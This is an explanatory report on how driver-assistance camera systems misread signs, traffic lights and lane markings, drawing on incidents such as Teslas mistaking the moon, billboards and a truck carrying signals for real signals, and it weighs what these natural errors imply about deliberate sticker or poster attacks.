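# Natural misreadings of road signs, traffic lights and lane markings, and what they imply about deliberate attacks

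## How driver-assistance systems read the road, and how a misreading becomes a driving error

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver, brake the car or steer it, while the driver remains responsible for the driving. Many rely on software to detect traffic signs, traffic lights and lane markings in images from a camera behind the windscreen. The software sometimes misreads the road even when nobody has tried to fool it. It has mistaken the moon for a yellow traffic light, and a stop sign on a billboard for a real one. Security researchers have also caused such errors deliberately, with stickers and printed posters. How much those attacks matter depends partly on how often the systems fail without them.

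SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The car controls either its steering or its speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, and the driver must watch the road throughout at both levels. *SAE Update* (2021) named these two levels "Driver Support Systems" to distinguish them from the automated driving of Levels 3 to 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes functions that only inform or warn from the scale, because they don't change the driver's role. A car that has only such functions counts as Level 0. "Driver assistance" covers everything from Level 0 to Level 2, including Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit and warns the driver or limits the speed. ISA has been mandatory in new EU cars since July 2024.

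### From the image to the brakes

A sign 200 metres away can occupy as little as 10 by 10 pixels in a camera image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker Qualcomm. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so the same sign is about 20 pixels across at 100 metres and 100 pixels across at 20 metres. Glare, darkness and bad weather further reduce the detail the camera captures.

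The software first detects patches of the image that may contain a sign or a light, then classifies them. Some networks do both in one pass, which is fast. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) instead describes a two-step system in which one network locates the sign and another examines a higher-resolution crop and assigns it to one of 35 classes. Such a classifier gives every class a confidence score. In the pipeline of *DARTS* (2018), an early study of attacks on sign recognition, the software accepts the best-scoring label only if its score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise discards the patch as a false detection.

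A traffic light's class depends mostly on its colour, and colours shade into one another. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, labelled lights using simple rules on hue, saturation and brightness, with hue ranges for red and yellow that overlap slightly. The rules agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lights. Relaxing the rule for yellow caught many more of the real yellow lights but also mislabelled many red lights as yellow.

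Lane markings require a different output, the position of the line. The software looks for long edges of contrast on the road surface and fits a curve to them. If that curve is in the wrong place, the result can be worse than if the software had found no line.

A single frame is poor evidence, so the software tracks each candidate over several. Lazar and colleagues tested this on scenes they had chosen for difficulty. Frame by frame, their detector found 73% of the signs (its recall), and 66% of its reports were correct (its precision). Two standard trackers raised precision to 70% and 72% by discarding detections that flickered, but recall fell to 68% and 69%. These trackers were designed for objects that cross the image at a steady speed, whereas signs speed up as the car approaches. At 30 metres per second, the sign in the example above takes more than three seconds to grow from 10 pixels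 to 20, but only two-thirds of a second to grow from 50 to 100. A tracker that allowed for this acceleration reached 74% recall at 71% precision.

Distance is harder than it looks. For a simple camera the width of an object in the image is

w = f · W / Z,

where W is its true width, Z its distance and f the focal length in pixels. One image yields w but cannot separate W from Z: a large sign far off and a small one nearby look the same. By the same geometry the full moon covers as much of the image as a 30-centimetre signal lamp some 33 metres away. Movement helps, because the lamp grows as the car approaches and the moon does not. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, removes the ambiguity for any object within its range.

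The car must then decide whether the sign or light applies to its own lane. Lazar and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a sign if it stands within 5 metres of the nearest lane and inside an outline drawn around the lanes. Only 64% of the signs it accepted were relevant, and it rejected 11% of the relevant signs. The same team's full pipeline, with camera and lidar, missed 0.49% of signs across more than 2,500 hours of driving. These figures come from a company's tests on its own data, and the two test sets differ, so they are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that a well-equipped system makes more errors in working out which road a sign belongs to than in detecting the sign.

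Traffic lights raise the same difficulty at every large junction. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) points out that a crude rule, picking the largest and topmost light in view, often fails at complex intersections. Where a detailed map gives the position of each light, software can project those positions into the image and match them to the detected lights. *TLD-READY* (2024) proposes doing without the map by matching the arrows in the signals to the arrows painted on the road, which are larger and easier to see than the lights. Some Teslas show drivers the result of this selection. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, in a Tesla Model Y owner's manual, the screen shows a light in an adjacent lane as faded, and the car does not stop for it.

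Maps also serve as a check on the camera. If the map shows no junction for the next kilometre, a roadside stop sign is suspect. But Tesla warns that even its most recent map data lack some traffic lights and stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras. Kia, in *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, lists navigation errors, new roads and roads under construction among the conditions that can disrupt its system. The system therefore needs a rule for which source takes priority when they disagree. Favouring the camera lets phantom signs through, while favouring the map can cause an outdated limit to override the temporary one at a construction site.

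The car acts only at this point, by showing a number, sounding a chime, braking or steering. It may also remember a sign it no longer detects. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, parked four production cars of recent model years in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four models still acted as if the sign were there, and dropped a stop sign from the display only after passing its position.

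Memory of this kind makes phantom signs more likely and missed signs less likely. Suppose that a car has ten chances to read a sign as it approaches and that one detection is enough. If each chance has a 1% probability of producing a phantom, the probability of at least one phantom is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If each chance has a 50% probability of missing a real sign, the probability of missing it every time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which they often are not on a real road. Snow on a sign spoils all ten views of it, and a picture of a stop sign looks like a stop sign in all ten.

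### Three kinds of error

A *false positive* is a report of a sign, light or line that is not there or does not apply. It usually starts in detection or classification. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, records a case from July 2021 in which a Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light and kept trying to slow down while its owner filmed.

A *false negative* occurs when a sign, light or line is present and applies, but the system does not report it. The error can arise at almost any point in the chain. For example, the camera may be unable to resolve a dirty sign, or the tracker may drop a distant one. Tesla gives the example of an intersection blocked from the camera's view, which the car may ignore.

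In a *relevance error*, the system reads a real sign or light correctly but wrongly takes it to apply to the car's own lane or road. Kia's list includes a sign on a nearby road and one between the main road and an exit. To the driver, this looks like any other false positive, because the dashboard shows a limit that does not apply. The error has its own name because it needs a different remedy. A sharper camera or a better classifier will not fix it, since the system already reads the sign correctly.

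### The price of a threshold

Designers can make phantom signs rarer by requiring the system to be more confident before it reports a sign, but it will then miss more real signs. This table illustrates the tradeoff with invented numbers for a car that passes 1,000 real stop signs and 10,000 objects that somewhat resemble one, such as red shop signs and advertisements.

| Confidence required (invented) | Real stop signs missed, of 1,000 | Phantom stop signs, from 10,000 look-alikes | Share of all reports that are phantoms |
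|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 400 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 40 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 2 | 0.2% |

Every setting in the table produces some errors. Changing the threshold lowers one error count only by raising the other, but a better classifier, or a second source such as a map, could lower both. The last column also depends on the surroundings. On a shopping street with ten times as many look-alikes, the same car and software at a setting of 0.50 would give 900 phantoms and 990 real signs.

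The best confidence threshold depends on what the car does with the reading. A speed display can use a fairly low threshold, since showing a wrong number does little harm. For hard braking on a motorway, a designer will want much more certainty and will accept that the function sometimes fails to act when it should.

Tesla's traffic-light function is unusual in that the car slows for every light it detects, including green and dark ones, and stops unless the driver confirms that it should continue. Tesla accepted many unnecessary slowdowns, which the driver has to override, so that the car would miss few red lights. Tesla also warns that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and lead to a collision.

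### The same misreading, with and without control of the car

The effect of a misreading depends on what the system does with it. A car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway might take the 50 km/h sign for an exit lane as its own limit. If the system only displays the limit, the driver sees an obviously wrong number and drives on. If it also gives warnings, the driver hears a needless chime. If it controls the speed, the car starts braking towards 50 km/h in fast traffic, and the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

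Steering errors leave the least time for correction. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that follows a false line two degrees off its course drifts sideways at about one metre per second. If the car is 1.9 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, it has about 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it reaches the edge in under a second.

The supervising driver is supposed to catch these errors, and can catch some of them in time. A wrong number on a display is easy to see and harmless unless the car acts on it. A car that slows early and gently for a phantom traffic light gives its driver time to press the accelerator. But if the car brakes abruptly, the car behind may already be too close by the time the driver understands what is happening.

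Misses pose a different problem. When the system overlooks a stop sign, it gives no visual or audible alert, so drivers can notice the omission only if they have been reading the road themselves. Tesla tells drivers never to assume that the car can see a light or sign just because they can. Kia reminds them that they are responsible for keeping to the speed limit. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), in its standard on the subject, lists inattention while using a Level 2 system as a hazard, along with mode confusion, in which the driver believes that a function is on when it is off. An argument that assumes the driver will intervene therefore relies on driver behavior that engineers already treat as a source of risk.

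### Accident and intent

A *natural misreading* is an unintended perception error caused by ordinary scenes, wear, weather or road works. A *deliberate attack* is a change that somebody makes to a sign, light, marking or scene in order to cause a perception error or a driving error. Intent distinguishes the two, even when the object is the same. If a band's fans put its sticker on a speed sign and a camera then reads 30 as 80, that is a natural misreading, but it is an attack if somebody designed the sticker to have that effect.

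Vehicle engineering has separate standards for accidental failures and deliberate attacks. The older ISO 26262 series covers faults such as broken components and software defects. ISO 21448 covers cases without such a fault, as when a camera works exactly as built but mistakes the moon for a traffic light. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that are poorly specified or perform too weakly for the situation. Possible causes of problems include weather, other road users and passive infrastructure. The standard applies to automation Levels 1 to 5 and emergency intervention systems, and expressly excludes cybersecurity threats. The first edition, published in June 2022, remains current, and a second has been at the working-draft stage since ISO opened a study of the draft on 3 July 2026.

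ISO/SAE 21434, published by ISO (2021) and SAE International, covers deliberate attacks and sets out how to manage cybersecurity risk over a vehicle's whole life. It too is still in its first edition. In a presentation titled *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), the manufacturer Eaton expected development of the next edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The standard is voluntary, but *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), administered by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has legal force in countries that apply it. Authorities there must refuse approval to a vehicle type whose maker has not assessed and treated the cyber risks. Supplement 3 to the regulation took effect on 10 January 2025, and a UN working group was still reviewing further amendments in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules.

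A doctored stop sign does not fit neatly into either of these two families. Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and someone who puts a sticker on a sign touches no component of the car. The regulation's annex of threats covers hacked servers, forged radio messages and a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, but has no entry for altered signs, lights or markings. Manufacturers must also consider "other relevant threats", which could include these. ISO 21448 covers the misreading itself, but not the cybersecurity threat that may have caused it.

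The camera records the same pixels whether a misleading image occurs naturally or is created deliberately. Intent can change how often such an image appears, where it appears and how much harm follows, and risk depends on all three. Dirty signs, low sun and exit-lane speed limits are part of everyday driving, and drivers already have to catch the errors they cause. The remaining question is what an attacker adds to these errors.

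## Incident reports of false traffic lights: the moon, the sun, roadside signs and lights carried on trucks

The best-known reports of false traffic lights come from Tesla owners who filmed their dashboard screens in 2020 and 2021 and posted the clips online. The screen shows a live picture of the road, including the traffic lights the car's software has detected. Press reports of the clips often confuse Autopilot, which combines cruise control with lane steering, and Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more expensive option that, despite its name, needs a supervising driver. Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, the function that slows the car for lights, in early 2020. It was still a beta feature in the summer of 2021, and owners had to switch it on themselves, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021).

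### The moon

In July 2021, Jordan Nelson was driving his Tesla on a North Carolina highway with a low, unusually yellow moon ahead of him, according to NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021). Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) describes a yellow traffic light that appeared on the car's screen, came closer and passed, followed by another. Nelson posted a video on Twitter, and a second Tesla owner replied with a video of the same error. The case is entry 145 in the AI Incident Database, which dates it 23 July in one field and 22 July in another, probably because Nelson posted late in the evening, American time.

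Accounts of what the car did differ. Nelson wrote that it "wanted to keep slowing down". Input's *Tesla's Autopilot thinks the moon is a big old traffic light* described gentle slowing at each phantom light. But Robitzki watched the same clip and reported a steady 64 mph in *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*. Somebody on Twitter asked Nelson about the discrepancy. According to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, he replied that the slowdown was not firm, but he noticed a slight hesitation whenever a light appeared. Both accounts can be true if the car lost less than about one mile per hour each time, since the screen shows speed in whole numbers. Nelson may also have pressed the accelerator.

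Tesla had not responded when SlashGear published its report, so any explanation of the error is inference. A yellow moon is round, bright and the right colour. It has no housing, but a real signal's dark housing may also be hard to see at dusk. It looks as large as a signal lamp about 33 metres away. A signal hanging 5.5 metres above the road at that distance would appear about seven degrees above the horizon, a plausible height for a low moon.

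The series of lights on the screen suggests that the software ignored the moon's constant size or gave it too little weight. If the software placed a lamp 33 metres ahead, a car going 64 mph would reach that spot in little more than a second. The lamp would then pass the car on the screen, but the moon would still be in the same place in the camera image, so the software would place another lamp ahead.

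Robitzki objects to calling the moon an "edge case", the industry's term for an unusual scenario, because people drive under it all the time. The objection is partly fair, but the moon probably has to be low, yellow and nearly in line with the road to cause this error, which rules out most night driving. When those conditions hold, every car on that stretch with the same software has much the same view, so the errors would come in clusters.

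### The sun

The clearest report of a false traffic light slowing a car involves the sun. In a thread on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, a driver describes driving into the sunset on a freeway at 65 mph. Wildfire smoke had turned the sun into a small red disc. The screen showed a red light several times, and the car slowed gradually, as it would for a real one. The post is undated, but the software version, 2020.36.3.1, suggests autumn 2020. The driver judged the disc to be about the size of a traffic light 100 feet (30 metres) away, which is a good estimate, since a 30-centimetre lamp about 32 metres away looks as large as the sun.

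Another driver in the thread was waiting at traffic lights in Seattle, facing the sun, when the car's screen showed the sun as a third light. It flickered between yellow and red and disappeared once the car moved off. He guessed that the real lights on either side had made the software more likely to accept another. The car's movement may also have helped the software rule out the sun as a traffic light. Tesla has not confirmed either explanation.

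A false traffic light on the screen may have little effect on how the car drives. In a separate, undated thread, *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Quirk*, an owner from Kansas City reported that his screen showed one yellow light after another as he drove on a highway under a hazy orange sun. He did not have FSD and was using only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, and it worked normally. The software detected and displayed the lights, but in his car it did not use them to control the speed.

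### Real signals on the back of a truck

In June 2021 the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted a video to Reddit in which traffic lights seemed to stream out of the truck ahead and fly over the car as he drove at about 80 mph. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game*, a follow-up clip showed that the cause was three traffic lights carried on the truck. They were switched off. The car never seemed to brake for them, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*.

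The software had detected real traffic lights, and *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a blog post from the same week, remarks that the computer was arguably doing it right. But the software misjudged their role, since signals carried as cargo do not control the road, so this was a relevance error, at least on the screen. The error probably did not affect the driving. Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control slows the car even for unlit signals, so the car should have slowed if the function had been on and had accepted these lights. Either the owner had not enabled it or some later check rejected the lights.

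The stream of lights probably has the same cause as Nelson's procession of moons. The software seems to have treated the truck's lights as stationary, as traffic lights normally are. It fixed a light to a point on the road, but when the car passed that point, the truck was still ahead, so the software placed its three signals again. To avoid the error, the software would need to detect that the lights were moving with the truck.

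Details of the case also changed as the clip spread. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights*, entry 533, attributes the Twitter post to the driver, but the account that posted the follow-up clip on Twitter credited it to "the author", evidently someone else. The entry also names FSD as the software, while Futurism and Jalopnik name Autopilot.

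### Letters on a flag

Objects that emit no light can also cause this kind of error. In October 2020 a Reddit user called cyntrex filmed the screen of a stationary Model 3 as it showed traffic lights changing between red and yellow. Two tall flags with the word "coop" in bold red and orange letters stood in front of the car at a service station. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) attributes the phantom lights to the round letters "o", whose colours seemed to alternate as the flags moved in the wind. That explanation fits the video, but it comes from the magazine, not Tesla. Because the car was not moving, the software also could not check whether the supposed lamps grew larger on approach.

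The service station's flags are more relevant to deliberate attacks than the moon is, because anyone can have a flag printed. They were ordinary advertising, made without knowledge of the software, yet they produced a false traffic light. But the car was parked, so the error did no harm, and the clip doesn't show whether the same flags would have slowed a moving car. In 2020 a Burger King sign did make a moving Tesla start to slow, but the software mistook it for a stop sign rather than a traffic light.

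### Reports from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of a Tesla repeating the moon or truck error. Tesla does not seem to have announced a fix for either, although Business Insider reported that an update had fixed the Burger King error. It is therefore unknown whether current software can still make the old errors. The lack of reports is some evidence of improvement, since anyone could have repeated the moon test, but it is weak evidence because a second moon video is much less likely to make the news than the first.

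In the Model S manual, as of July 2026, Tesla still calls the function a beta feature and warns that it may "inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign", causing the car to slow unexpectedly. Reports of unexpected braking from all causes have fallen sharply after software updates, according to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), but that is little evidence about traffic lights in particular.

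Most of the recent cases involve real signals. In spring 2026, shortly after FSD became available in the Netherlands, Maximilian Bladt posted a video of his car braking at a green light. He was in the left lane of a street with a separate light for each lane, according to the Miami Herald. If the software applied the other lane's signal to his car, this was a relevance error, but nobody outside Tesla can check that from the video.

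Low sun can be mistaken for a traffic light, and it may also obscure real ones. *NHTSA ODI #11720989* (vindecoder.site, 2026) reproduces an American owner's complaint to the regulator that a 2026 Model Y using FSD hesitated, accelerated and then braked abruptly while turning left on a green arrow on 26 February 2026. The owner said the SUV behind had nearly hit the car, and believed that sunlight on the signal had made it hard for the car to read. InsideEVs' *All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better* mentions another owner who blamed direct glare when FSD misread a yellow light. Drivers cannot tell from the sun's position which input led the software to brake.

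No similar traffic-light video of another manufacturer's cars seems to have circulated. The closest case involves Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024) reports that an L9 Pro mistook a picture of a truck on a roadside billboard for a real truck and braked, and a car ran into it from behind. Li Auto investigated and confirmed the misreading, which is firmer evidence about cause than any of the Tesla clips provides. The case also shows that braking hard for a phantom object can lead to a collision.

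### Displayed lights and actual slowing

The older Tesla reports look less alarming once the picture on the screen is separated from the movement of the car.

| Report | On the screen | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, North Carolina, July 2021 | One yellow light after another | Slight hesitation, by the driver's account |
| Moon, second owner, July 2021 | The same error | Not reported |
| Red sun at 65 mph, probably autumn 2020 | A red light, several times | Gradual slowing, by the driver's account |
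| Sun at a junction in Seattle, probably autumn 2020 | A third light, yellow and red by turns | None, car stationary |
| Orange sun on a highway, undated | One yellow light after another | None, only cruise control in use |
| Truck carrying signals, June 2021 | A stream of lights | No braking apparent |
| "Coop" flags, October 2020 | Lights changing between red and yellow | None, car stationary |

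Only two of the seven reports describe any slowing, and in both the only evidence is the driver's word. Neither driver describes hard braking, and none of the reports mentions a collision or a near miss.

If genuine, a video of this kind proves that the software can make a certain error. It cannot establish how often the error occurs, because nobody knows how many cars passed through similar scenes without trouble or how many drivers saw a phantom light and did not film it. Dutch owners drove more than 10 million kilometres with FSD in less than a month, according to the Miami Herald. Bladt's video shows only that there was at least one error, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate of one in 10 million kilometres.

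The number of articles also doesn't show how often the error happens. Entry 145 in the AI Incident Database lists three reports, but one is Nelson's own post, another is Business Insider's article about it, and the third is a CNN journalist's account of a ride with FSD. News coverage can also make an error from a single drive sound habitual. IFLScience wrote in *Tesla Autopilot Is Mistaking The Moon For Amber Traffic Lights* that the system "keeps mistaking full moons" for amber lights and was scaring owners.

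People are more likely to share a video of a car braking for the moon, which is funny, than one of a car reading a dirty signal half a second late. OECD's *Tesla FSD AI Misclassifies Horse-Drawn Carriage as Truck During Test Drive* (2022) describes a harmless error that spread widely as a clip of the car's screen. Errors are also easier to notice when a car displays what it detects. A car that shows only a speed and a warning symbol could detect the same false light and do nothing about it, without the driver knowing. Tesla's prominence in these reports therefore cannot show that its software is worse than anyone else's. Li Auto's cars also have a detailed display, and in another viral clip, an L9 near a cemetery showed a crowd of people where its owner saw none, according to CarNewsChina's *Li L9 ADAS system detected 'ghosts' near a cemetery in China* (2023).

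A manufacturer can supply the total number of tests that incident reports lack, but those tests may leave out false traffic lights. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents evidence on FSD in Europe, reports more than 230,000 tests in six cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. That still allows for as many as 2,300 failures, and the overall figure does not separate traffic lights from roundabouts and crosswalks. Each test also starts from a known road feature, so the count could entirely miss phantom lights, which appear where there is no such feature.

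The clips also favor false lights over missed ones, because a driver can easily film a false light on the screen, while a missed light leaves nothing there to film and the driver is busy braking. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025, the problem described in its *ODI Resume* (2025) included cars that had driven through real red lights.

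## Incident reports of false stop signs: billboards, advertisements, vehicles and printed clothing

The Tesla function that slows the car for traffic lights also stops it for stop signs, where the driver has less control. The driver can continue through a light by briefly pressing the accelerator, but at a stop sign, according to the manual, that press has no effect until the car has stopped, because Tesla did not design the car to pass a stop sign without stopping. The driver can still take over, for example by braking to cancel cruise control, but braking is an awkward way to correct a car that is already slowing for no reason. A false stop sign is therefore more likely than a false traffic light to bring the car to a standstill.

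### The Burger King sign

In May 2020, a few weeks after Tesla released the function, the YouTube channel EV.network posted a video of a Tesla reacting to a Burger King sign. The car had just come over a hill, and the sign stood further down. In Business Insider's *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign* (2020), the driver says the car announced a stop for traffic control "over and over again, and then it figures it out". Business Insider wrote a year later that the road had a 40-mph limit and that the car began to slow before carrying on. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* reports that the car stopped completely, but that summary is AI-generated and the driver's account does not support it. The entry records no injury or damage.

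A restaurant logo with red lettering resembles a stop sign only when the image is small or blurred. The hill may have contributed to the error, since a tall sign at the bottom of a slope can appear to be at about the height of an ordinary road sign when seen from the top. The camera would have captured more detail as the car got closer, which fits the driver's remark that the software corrected the error.

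Burger King turned the video into an advertisement and gave away Whoppers for one day, 23 June 2020. Business Insider describes a free burger for "smart car" owners who posted a photo at a restaurant. The Next Web, in *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020), understood that owners had to document the car slowing down, and called the offer irresponsible because it encouraged people to use their phones at the wheel. In *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*, Electrek found several owners who had posted pictures but none who had reproduced the error. This is weak evidence of how common the error was, since the offer lasted a day and a photo may have been enough.

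The advertisement also made a single filmed error look like a recurring problem. In its entry for the Cannes Lions (2021), an advertising award, the agency Publicis Latvia wrote that "some autonomous cars" had confused the signs, and estimated that more than 10 million people had heard of the campaign within a week. The original video had drawn just over 1,000 views in six weeks. Gizmodo noticed that somebody had apparently altered the map on the car's screen in the advertisement, probably to hide the location. This would have made it hard to find the place and repeat the error.

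Business Insider reports that Tesla solved the problem in a later software update, but does not say how. Tesla could plausibly have added pictures of Burger King signs to the training images, labelled as something other than stop signs. That can work for a logo, because it looks different from a stop sign, but it would not work for a photograph of a stop sign.

### The school-bus billboard

Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on the same stretch of road, which had no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard reminding motorists to stop for school buses. It showed a large stop sign beside a police officer, whom Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* described as a 20-foot-tall cop. Weedman posted his discovery on Twitter on 14 April 2021. According to Futurism, a follow-up video shows the car slowing from 35 mph to a full stop in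 the middle of the road with Autopilot on.

The billboard incident is better evidence than the clips of the moon, because the error recurred at a fixed place and the owner identified a likely cause, then filmed the car doing it again. But he could not remove the billboard to see whether the braking stopped, and a stop sign entered by mistake in the car's map could also make it stop at the same spot every time. The billboard is still much more likely to be the cause, since it showed a large picture of a stop sign in plain view. Driving past after the advertisement had changed would have shown which was the cause, but nobody seems to have reported doing so.

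The software mislabelled the Burger King sign, but here its label was right in a sense, because the picture did show a stop sign with the correct shape, colour and lettering. A better classifier would only have been more confident in that label. To reject the picture, the software has to use something other than the picture's appearance, such as its size, its height above the road, how it moves in the image, or whether the map shows a junction there.

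Size and height give a camera limited help in telling a printed stop sign from a real one. The printed sign was tens of feet above the roadway, according to KnowTechie, a technology site, which is enough for a person to rule it out. But a camera cannot work out a sign's height without knowing its distance. Suppose a printed sign is 3 metres wide, 200 metres away and 10 metres above the camera (these figures are invented). It covers as many pixels as a real sign 75 centimetres wide at 50 metres. If the software treats the printed sign as the real one, it also divides the height by four and places the sign 2.5 metres above the camera. That is rather high for a stop sign but plausible, and it might be correct for a real sign on a road that climbs ahead of the car.

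As a car approaches, a nearby real sign grows faster in the camera image than a picture of a sign on a distant billboard. After the car has driven 25 metres, a real sign that was 50 metres away looks twice as wide, while the picture on a billboard that was 200 metres away looks only 14% wider. At 35 mph those 25 metres take about 1.6 seconds, which is soon enough if the software uses the difference. Lidar would help even sooner because it measures distance, and an object that looks as wide at 200 metres as a stop sign does at 50 must be 3 metres wide, larger than any real stop sign. Neither method would catch a life-size picture of a stop sign at the roadside, at the normal height. Researchers have also deliberately put phantom signs into digital billboards.

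### Larger signs and early stops

A report from August 2022 suggests that Tesla's software relied on an assumed size for stop signs, at least for a time. Owners testing a beta version of FSD had complained that their cars stopped too far back from some stop signs. One of them, a Twitter user called Cowcumber, noticed that this happened on particular exit ramps and measured the signs. The one on the ramp was just over 48 inches tall and those in the neighbourhood were 30 inches, according to The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs*. Another owner, Omar Qazi, had noticed early stops on a San Francisco street with very large signs. In his video, the car's screen shows a sign several feet short of the junction, between two parked cars, when it stands near the crosswalk.

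The geometry is simple. As before, the image width of a sign is w = f · W / Z. If the software assumes a standard width W₀ in place of W, it calculates the distance as

Z′ = f · W₀ / w = Z · (W₀ / W).

A sign 20% wider than the standard therefore seems to be at 1/1.2, or 83%, of its true distance, about 17% nearer. For a 48-inch sign and an assumed width of 30 inches the ratio is 0.625, so the sign seems 37.5% nearer. (Cowcumber guessed 60%, which is how much larger the sign is.)

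| True distance of a 48-inch sign | Distance if the software assumes 30 inches | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 50 m | 30 m |
| 40 m | 25 m | 15 m |
| 8 m | 5 m | 3 m |

The error shrinks as the car approaches. Software that fixed the sign's position at first sight would stop the car 30 metres short. Software that kept updating its estimate would brake too early, then place the sign further on and stop the car a few metres short at most. Qazi's "several feet" fits the second pattern better.

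All this is inference. The Drive could not ask Tesla, which had dissolved its press department, and some owners disagreed with the explanation. They believed that the software located signs by timing, so that size made no difference. Such a method exists in principle. If the car travels at speed v, the image of a fixed sign grows at the rate dw/dt = f · W · v / Z², and dividing the width by its rate of growth gives

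w / (dw/dt) = Z / v.

The sign's true width cancels out. The right-hand side is the time until the car reaches the sign, and multiplying it by the car's speed gives the distance. But the sign's apparent growth becomes hard to measure as the car slows almost to a stop, which is when it has to choose its stopping point.

Cowcumber's measurements cannot be used to distinguish between these accounts, because exit ramps differ from neighbourhood streets in slope, approach speed and stop-line position as well as sign size. A proper test would put a 30-inch sign and then a 48-inch sign on the same post. If the software assumes a standard width, that would also help explain the billboard error.

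### Signs on vehicles and in people's hands

Stop signs also appear on things that move. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, showed a collection of awkward examples in talks in 2020. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* mentions signs waved by construction workers and others hanging off school buses. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company, also describes signs that apply only some of the time, such as one on a swinging gate. Stopping for such a sign when it does not apply is a relevance error, unlike stopping for the billboard, which never carried a real sign.

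Two videos by Tesla owner Fred Hassen show the software responding correctly to unusual stop signs in the function's first weeks. In the first, from April 2020, the car comes to a full stop when a worker at a construction site holds up a stop sign, according to Tesla North's *Video Shows Tesla Stopping for Hand-Held Stop Sign at Construction Site* (2020). In the second, the car follows a vehicle with a stop sign attached to its rear. Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* (2020) reports that the software distinguished this sign from a real one. It may have done so because the sign stayed the same size while both vehicles moved. That clue would be missing if the vehicle in front stopped at a junction.

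A car that stops for one worker's sign may not stop for the next. Tesla's manual warns that the function "may or may not" stop at temporary stop signs, such as those in construction areas. Futurism's *Watch a Self-Driving Tesla Get Completely Baffled by a Road Worker* describes a video of FSD 12.4.1, a version from mid-2024, in which a Tesla met a worker in orange safety gear carrying a stop sign and steered left as if to go around him. The car then sat on the yellow centre line for several seconds while he gestured for it to move. The driver took the wheel when a vehicle came the other way.

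Drivers must stop for a crossing guard's sign just as they must for one on a post. US law also generally requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus with its stop sign out, unless a median divides the road. The sign folds against the side of the bus when not in use, so whether drivers must stop for it can depend on its position.

### Printed clothing

The best-known test with clothing used Waymo robotaxis, which are driverless rather than driver-assisted. In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, wore a T-shirt printed with a stop sign and showed it to passing Waymos, which stopped. In his first attempts he stepped out from behind parked cars, and viewers objected that the Waymos might have been stopping for a pedestrian about to enter the road. Carr then stood on the pavement. Mulach, writing for the Australian site CarExpert, counted three stops in four further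 tries and reported that a car drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. The car site Carscoops reported less consistent results at night and suggested that the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

This was an informal test by a man who wanted an entertaining video and chose what to publish. Even if the four tries were independent and fairly reported, three stops out of four are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). He does not seem to have stood in the same place in a plain shirt, which would have shown how often the cars stop for any man at the kerb. A car did resume when he hid the shirt, which is some evidence that the print mattered.

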